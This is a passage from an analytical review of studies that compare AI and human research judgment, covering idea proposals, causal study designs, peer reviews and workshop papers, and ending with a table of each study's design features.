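The AI proposals came from a much larger pool than the human ones. The model generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, including coding, safety and factuality. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 per topic, which the model wrote up and ranked in a five-round tournament. Reviewers saw the top 49 of roughly 1,400 AI proposals, but only one proposal from each of the 49 people. The people generally hadn't saved their best ideas for the study, either. Of the 49 people, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and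 on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they'd had.

The model probably gained little from having so many proposals to choose from, because it ranked them poorly. Its rankings agreed with the reviewers' verdicts 53.3% of the time, where chance would be 50%, so its top 49 were close to a random sample. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time. Reviewers of finished papers at two large machine-learning conferences agree 66% and 72% of the time, which suggests that a proposal alone gives an expert too little information to judge it reliably.

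*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, tested whether the scores changed once the ideas were carried out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them a human or an AI idea. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of these measures. With only 43 projects, this change in ranking is less certain than the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores.

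Human researchers carried out both the AI and the human ideas, so the agents' coding or persistence can't explain the change. The first reviewers had evidently overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. A method can look novel because it doesn't work and so nobody has published it.

This matters for any study that grades plans apart from outcomes. Hiding results from reviewers while they grade stops them from rewarding luck, but luck should roughly cancel out across a whole arm. If one arm's plans get good grades and then fail more often than the other's, the plans were worse than their grades suggested. Reviewers should therefore grade each log both before and after seeing the results, and analysts should report the gap between the arms for both grades.

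Even then, a fall in the AI arm's grades would be harder to interpret than in the follow-up. Each arm would be carrying out its own plans, so the fall could come from bad plans or from clumsy execution of good ones. Agents are cheap enough to run that they could also carry out copies of the human plans, which would help to distinguish the two causes.

Jia Liu and colleagues found a near tie between human and AI physics plans, but carrying out the plans could also shift the result in favor of either side.

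### Designing a study and choosing its question

TasteVal gives its participants a fixed problem, so it can't show who would pick a better one. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested the choice of question and the design of the study separately. For their test, SnyderBench, they asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times, which produced over 260 usable proposals.

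For the human proposals, Hall and Myers used condensed versions of highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser. Graders compared one AI proposal with one of Snyder's without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming nobody knew the answer yet, which proposal would teach us more about something important. Some graders were AI models and the rest were PhD candidates in American politics, whom Hall and Myers chose because they didn't know Snyder's work well.

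GPT-4's designs won 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost all the new frontier models beat Snyder on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, where an accident of law or timing divides similar cases almost at random. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports a 93% win rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

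The models did much worse on the choice of question. According to 杨, no model from before 2026 and no OpenAI model won more than half of these comparisons. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was significantly better than Snyder. The newer Fable 5.2 was not, so Fable 5.1's result may have been luck, which wouldn't be surprising with 19 models and at most 15 proposals from each.

Snyder's papers are an odd human reference for the design result. Many are decades old, and political scientists have become much stricter about causal evidence since. The models also learned from summaries of 22 of his papers. On the other hand, a highly cited paper is a selected success, like the published method in Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Snyder also had to find the data and finish the study, whereas a model can propose an elegant natural experiment for which no usable records exist. Given what happened to the AI ideas in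 the 2025 follow-up, it would be worth knowing how many of the winning designs a researcher could carry out.

The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether a good question might be a "relational good", something people value because a human made it. That explanation doesn't fit a blinded test very well, because a grader who can't tell who asked a question has no reason to value it for its author. The effect could appear only if the blinding had failed, which might have happened in places, since a question from the 1990s can sound like it's from that time.

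Graders can have a consistent preference on average even when they agree on individual pairs barely more often than chance. If every grader independently picks Snyder's question in 60% of pairs, two graders will agree only 52% of the time, yet the group still prefers Snyder's questions. Reviewers of research logs may also show low agreement on whether a line of work was worth pursuing. They should grade that separately from whether the experiments support the conclusion, so that disagreement about the choice of work doesn't add noise to the grades for the evidence.

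### Reviewing other people's papers

Research judgment also includes spotting a study's weaknesses, and this is where AI has most clearly outperformed humans. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) collected 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a draft before its authors send it to a journal. These reviews were unusually good, with 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rating the one they received as high or very high quality.

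Claude Opus 4.8 wrote only one review of each paper, so nobody could pick its best attempt. In one version, it had only the anonymised manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers. In another, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. The human reviewers could consult supplementary files, which gave them an advantage over the model in the first version.

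Many of the human reviews are older than ChatGPT, so there is little doubt that people wrote them. But because the papers are also old, the model's training data may include work published after the draft, possibly even the corrected version of the paper. King and Worthington ran a separate check for this.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the pairs, so the judge and the reviewer came from different companies. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when the judge also had the full manuscript, it chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never chose a human review in both orders. For the original comparisons, a chart by King and Worthington shows the AI review ahead in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in each area, such as methods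 or framing.

Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing who had written which. They too preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

The editors gave only 30 judgments, but these matter more than the AI judges' because AI judges can favor AI text, as the main ones in the physics study seemed to. However, if the editors mostly agreed with one another, their 30 judgments on ten pairs carry little more information than ten would. Even if the AI review had won all ten pairs, the 95% interval for its true win rate would start at 69%. The editors' judgments therefore support a clear preference for the AI reviews, but they can't confirm one as strong as GPT-5.5's.

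An editor reading the two reviews side by side could probably often have recognised the AI one. Most of the experiments on people suggest that any resulting label effect would more likely have hurt the AI than helped it.

King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge was biased toward familiar prose. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. This is probably the paper's most persuasive result, because whether a claim about a manuscript is correct depends much less on the judge's taste.

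Other comparisons have been closer. King and Worthington cite a comparison of reviews for 119 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another for 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two blinded editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. For *CMU Paper Reviewer*, expert scientists judged each point in a review separately, and GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is better than it sounds, because if a paper has three human reviewers, a model exactly as good as they are would come first only a quarter of the time, leaving ties aside.

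The same project shows why each point in a thorough-looking review needs checking. Its reviewing tool made 4.7 points per paper, of which 95.5% were sound. Two other public tools made 11.1 and 18.6 points per paper, of which 59.8% and 57.6% were sound, respectively. A grader who rewarded coverage alone might well have preferred the longer lists.

Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, considers the Harvard result limited evidence that AI can help authors improve their papers, but thinks publication decisions still need an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. The claim that AI can help authors improve their papers is partly an inference, since King and Worthington didn't measure whether the comments led to better papers.

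Good criticism doesn't guarantee good research either. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made little use of the sound criticism they got from their AI reviewers. A model could review papers better than paid experts and still produce a log that those experts would mark down.

### Whole papers at a workshop

A conference already collects human papers and reviews them without the authors' names, so adding AI papers is an easy way to make a blinded comparison. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* with The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper. They used AI Scientist-v2, the version that works without human code templates.

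With the organisers' permission, the team sent three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 that reviewed 43 papers. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because it had decided beforehand to withdraw all three. The other two did not meet the workshop's standard for acceptance. The team's researchers thought that one of the three papers was good enough for the workshop and that none was good enough for the main conference.

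The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions overall and one of the three AI papers. If the AI papers had been as good as the average human paper, about two of the three would be expected to pass, but there would still be a 22% chance of one or none passing. One acceptance in three is consistent with a true acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%. The result shows that the system could write an acceptable workshop paper in 2025, but it is almost no evidence of how AI and human papers compared on average.

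There were so few AI papers that, if reviewers had tried to spot them and guessed as well as the four physicists did, more than four in five of the papers they took for AI would have been written by people. Any prejudice against AI would then have lowered some human authors' scores too.

Team members also selected the three papers from a larger set that the system had produced. They picked the most promising outputs at each stage, then chose the final three by checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code ran and worked as intended, and the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, but among others and at greater cost.

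Their argument supports the claim that the system can write an acceptable paper, but not any claim about how good its papers usually are. Suppose only 5% of a system's papers are acceptable. A batch of 20 will still contain at least one acceptable paper 64% of the time, and a developer who can find it can report a success. Readers who never hear about the other 19 will greatly overestimate the system. Yamada and colleagues used fairly basic criteria for the final choice, which limits how much selection at that stage could have improved their result, but filtering at every earlier stage adds to the effect.

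Human authors also abandon projects and don't list them when they submit. A fair comparison would need the number of failed attempts on both sides, which complete logs would include.

The choice of venue probably helped. The successful paper reported negative results, and the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was looking for interesting ones. One of the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied also wrote up a negative result, and an expert on the question gave that paper the lowest possible overall score. The papers differ in many ways, but a paper about a failed method is much easier to get accepted where reviewers have asked for such papers.

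Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer, which rated recent models' papers, on average, as close to borderline acceptable for a workshop. They tested the reviewer on human papers submitted to ICLR. For 2025, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers was 66%, the same as for human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. But its errors were more often wrong acceptances, and the committees' were more often wrong rejections. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. This leniency makes it a poor judge of papers near the borderline, where the AI papers were.

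### METR's judgment tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks whose answers a program can't easily check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. The summary doesn't mention any human designs among those scored, or any attempt to hide that the designs came from AI.

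The verdict is therefore good evidence on whether METR could use the designs, but not on how they compare with human ones.

Newsroom America reports that scores have also risen, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reaching a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can apparently pass the bar and still be useless to the people who scored it. If the same staff scored the older and newer designs equally strictly, the improvement doesn't depend on a human baseline. But graders who know which model is the newest may expect more from it, so hiding the model's name would help even when every entry is by AI. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

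In another task, models rated critiques of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This format avoids most of the problems with blinding because each output is a number. A program can measure how far that number is from a reference answer, so a grader's opinion of AI doesn't affect the measurement.

It is then difficult to find a reference to compare grades against. Baig and colleagues used a similar format, in which AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the final 92 pairs include only preferences they had reported with strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

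Fable 5 was clearly worse than people at predicting what experts prefer. It is less certain that it was worse at recognising good research, because a model that judged better than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The test covered only proposals, and Si and colleagues' follow-up showed how much expert opinion of an idea can change once somebody tries it. Discussion and the confidence filter make the labels more consistent, but an idea that experts agree is good can still fail.

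According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. This is another sign that results on checkable tasks may not carry over to ordinary research. People disagree about how to interpret the gap. Real tasks may be harder for humans too, which a human comparison group would show.

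### How close each study came to the full design

None of these studies has all five features in the table. Budget matching is rare, in part because many of the human texts were written before the studies began. In the table, "partly" means people and AI had some of the same limits or materials, and a dash means the study had no human arm, so the feature doesn't apply.

| Study and what it graded | Human arm | Same task | Matched budget | Hidden authorship | Full log graded |
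|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), ideas | Yes | Same topics | No | Yes | No |
| Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), papers from those ideas | Yes, for the ideas | Same topics | Partly | Yes | No |
| Jia Liu and colleagues, research plans | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but reviewers were right 77% of the time | No |
| Hall and Myers, study designs and questions | Published papers | No | No | Yes | No |
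| King and Worthington, peer reviews | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Yamada and colleagues, workshop papers | Other submissions | Same theme | No | Yes | No |
| METR's maintainer review, code patches | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, experimental results | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not needed, scored by program | No |
| METR's evaluation-design task | None reported | – | – | None reported | No |
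| Kirgis and colleagues, papers | No | – | – | No | Only by the research team |
| *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, agent runs | No | – | – | Only which agent | Yes |
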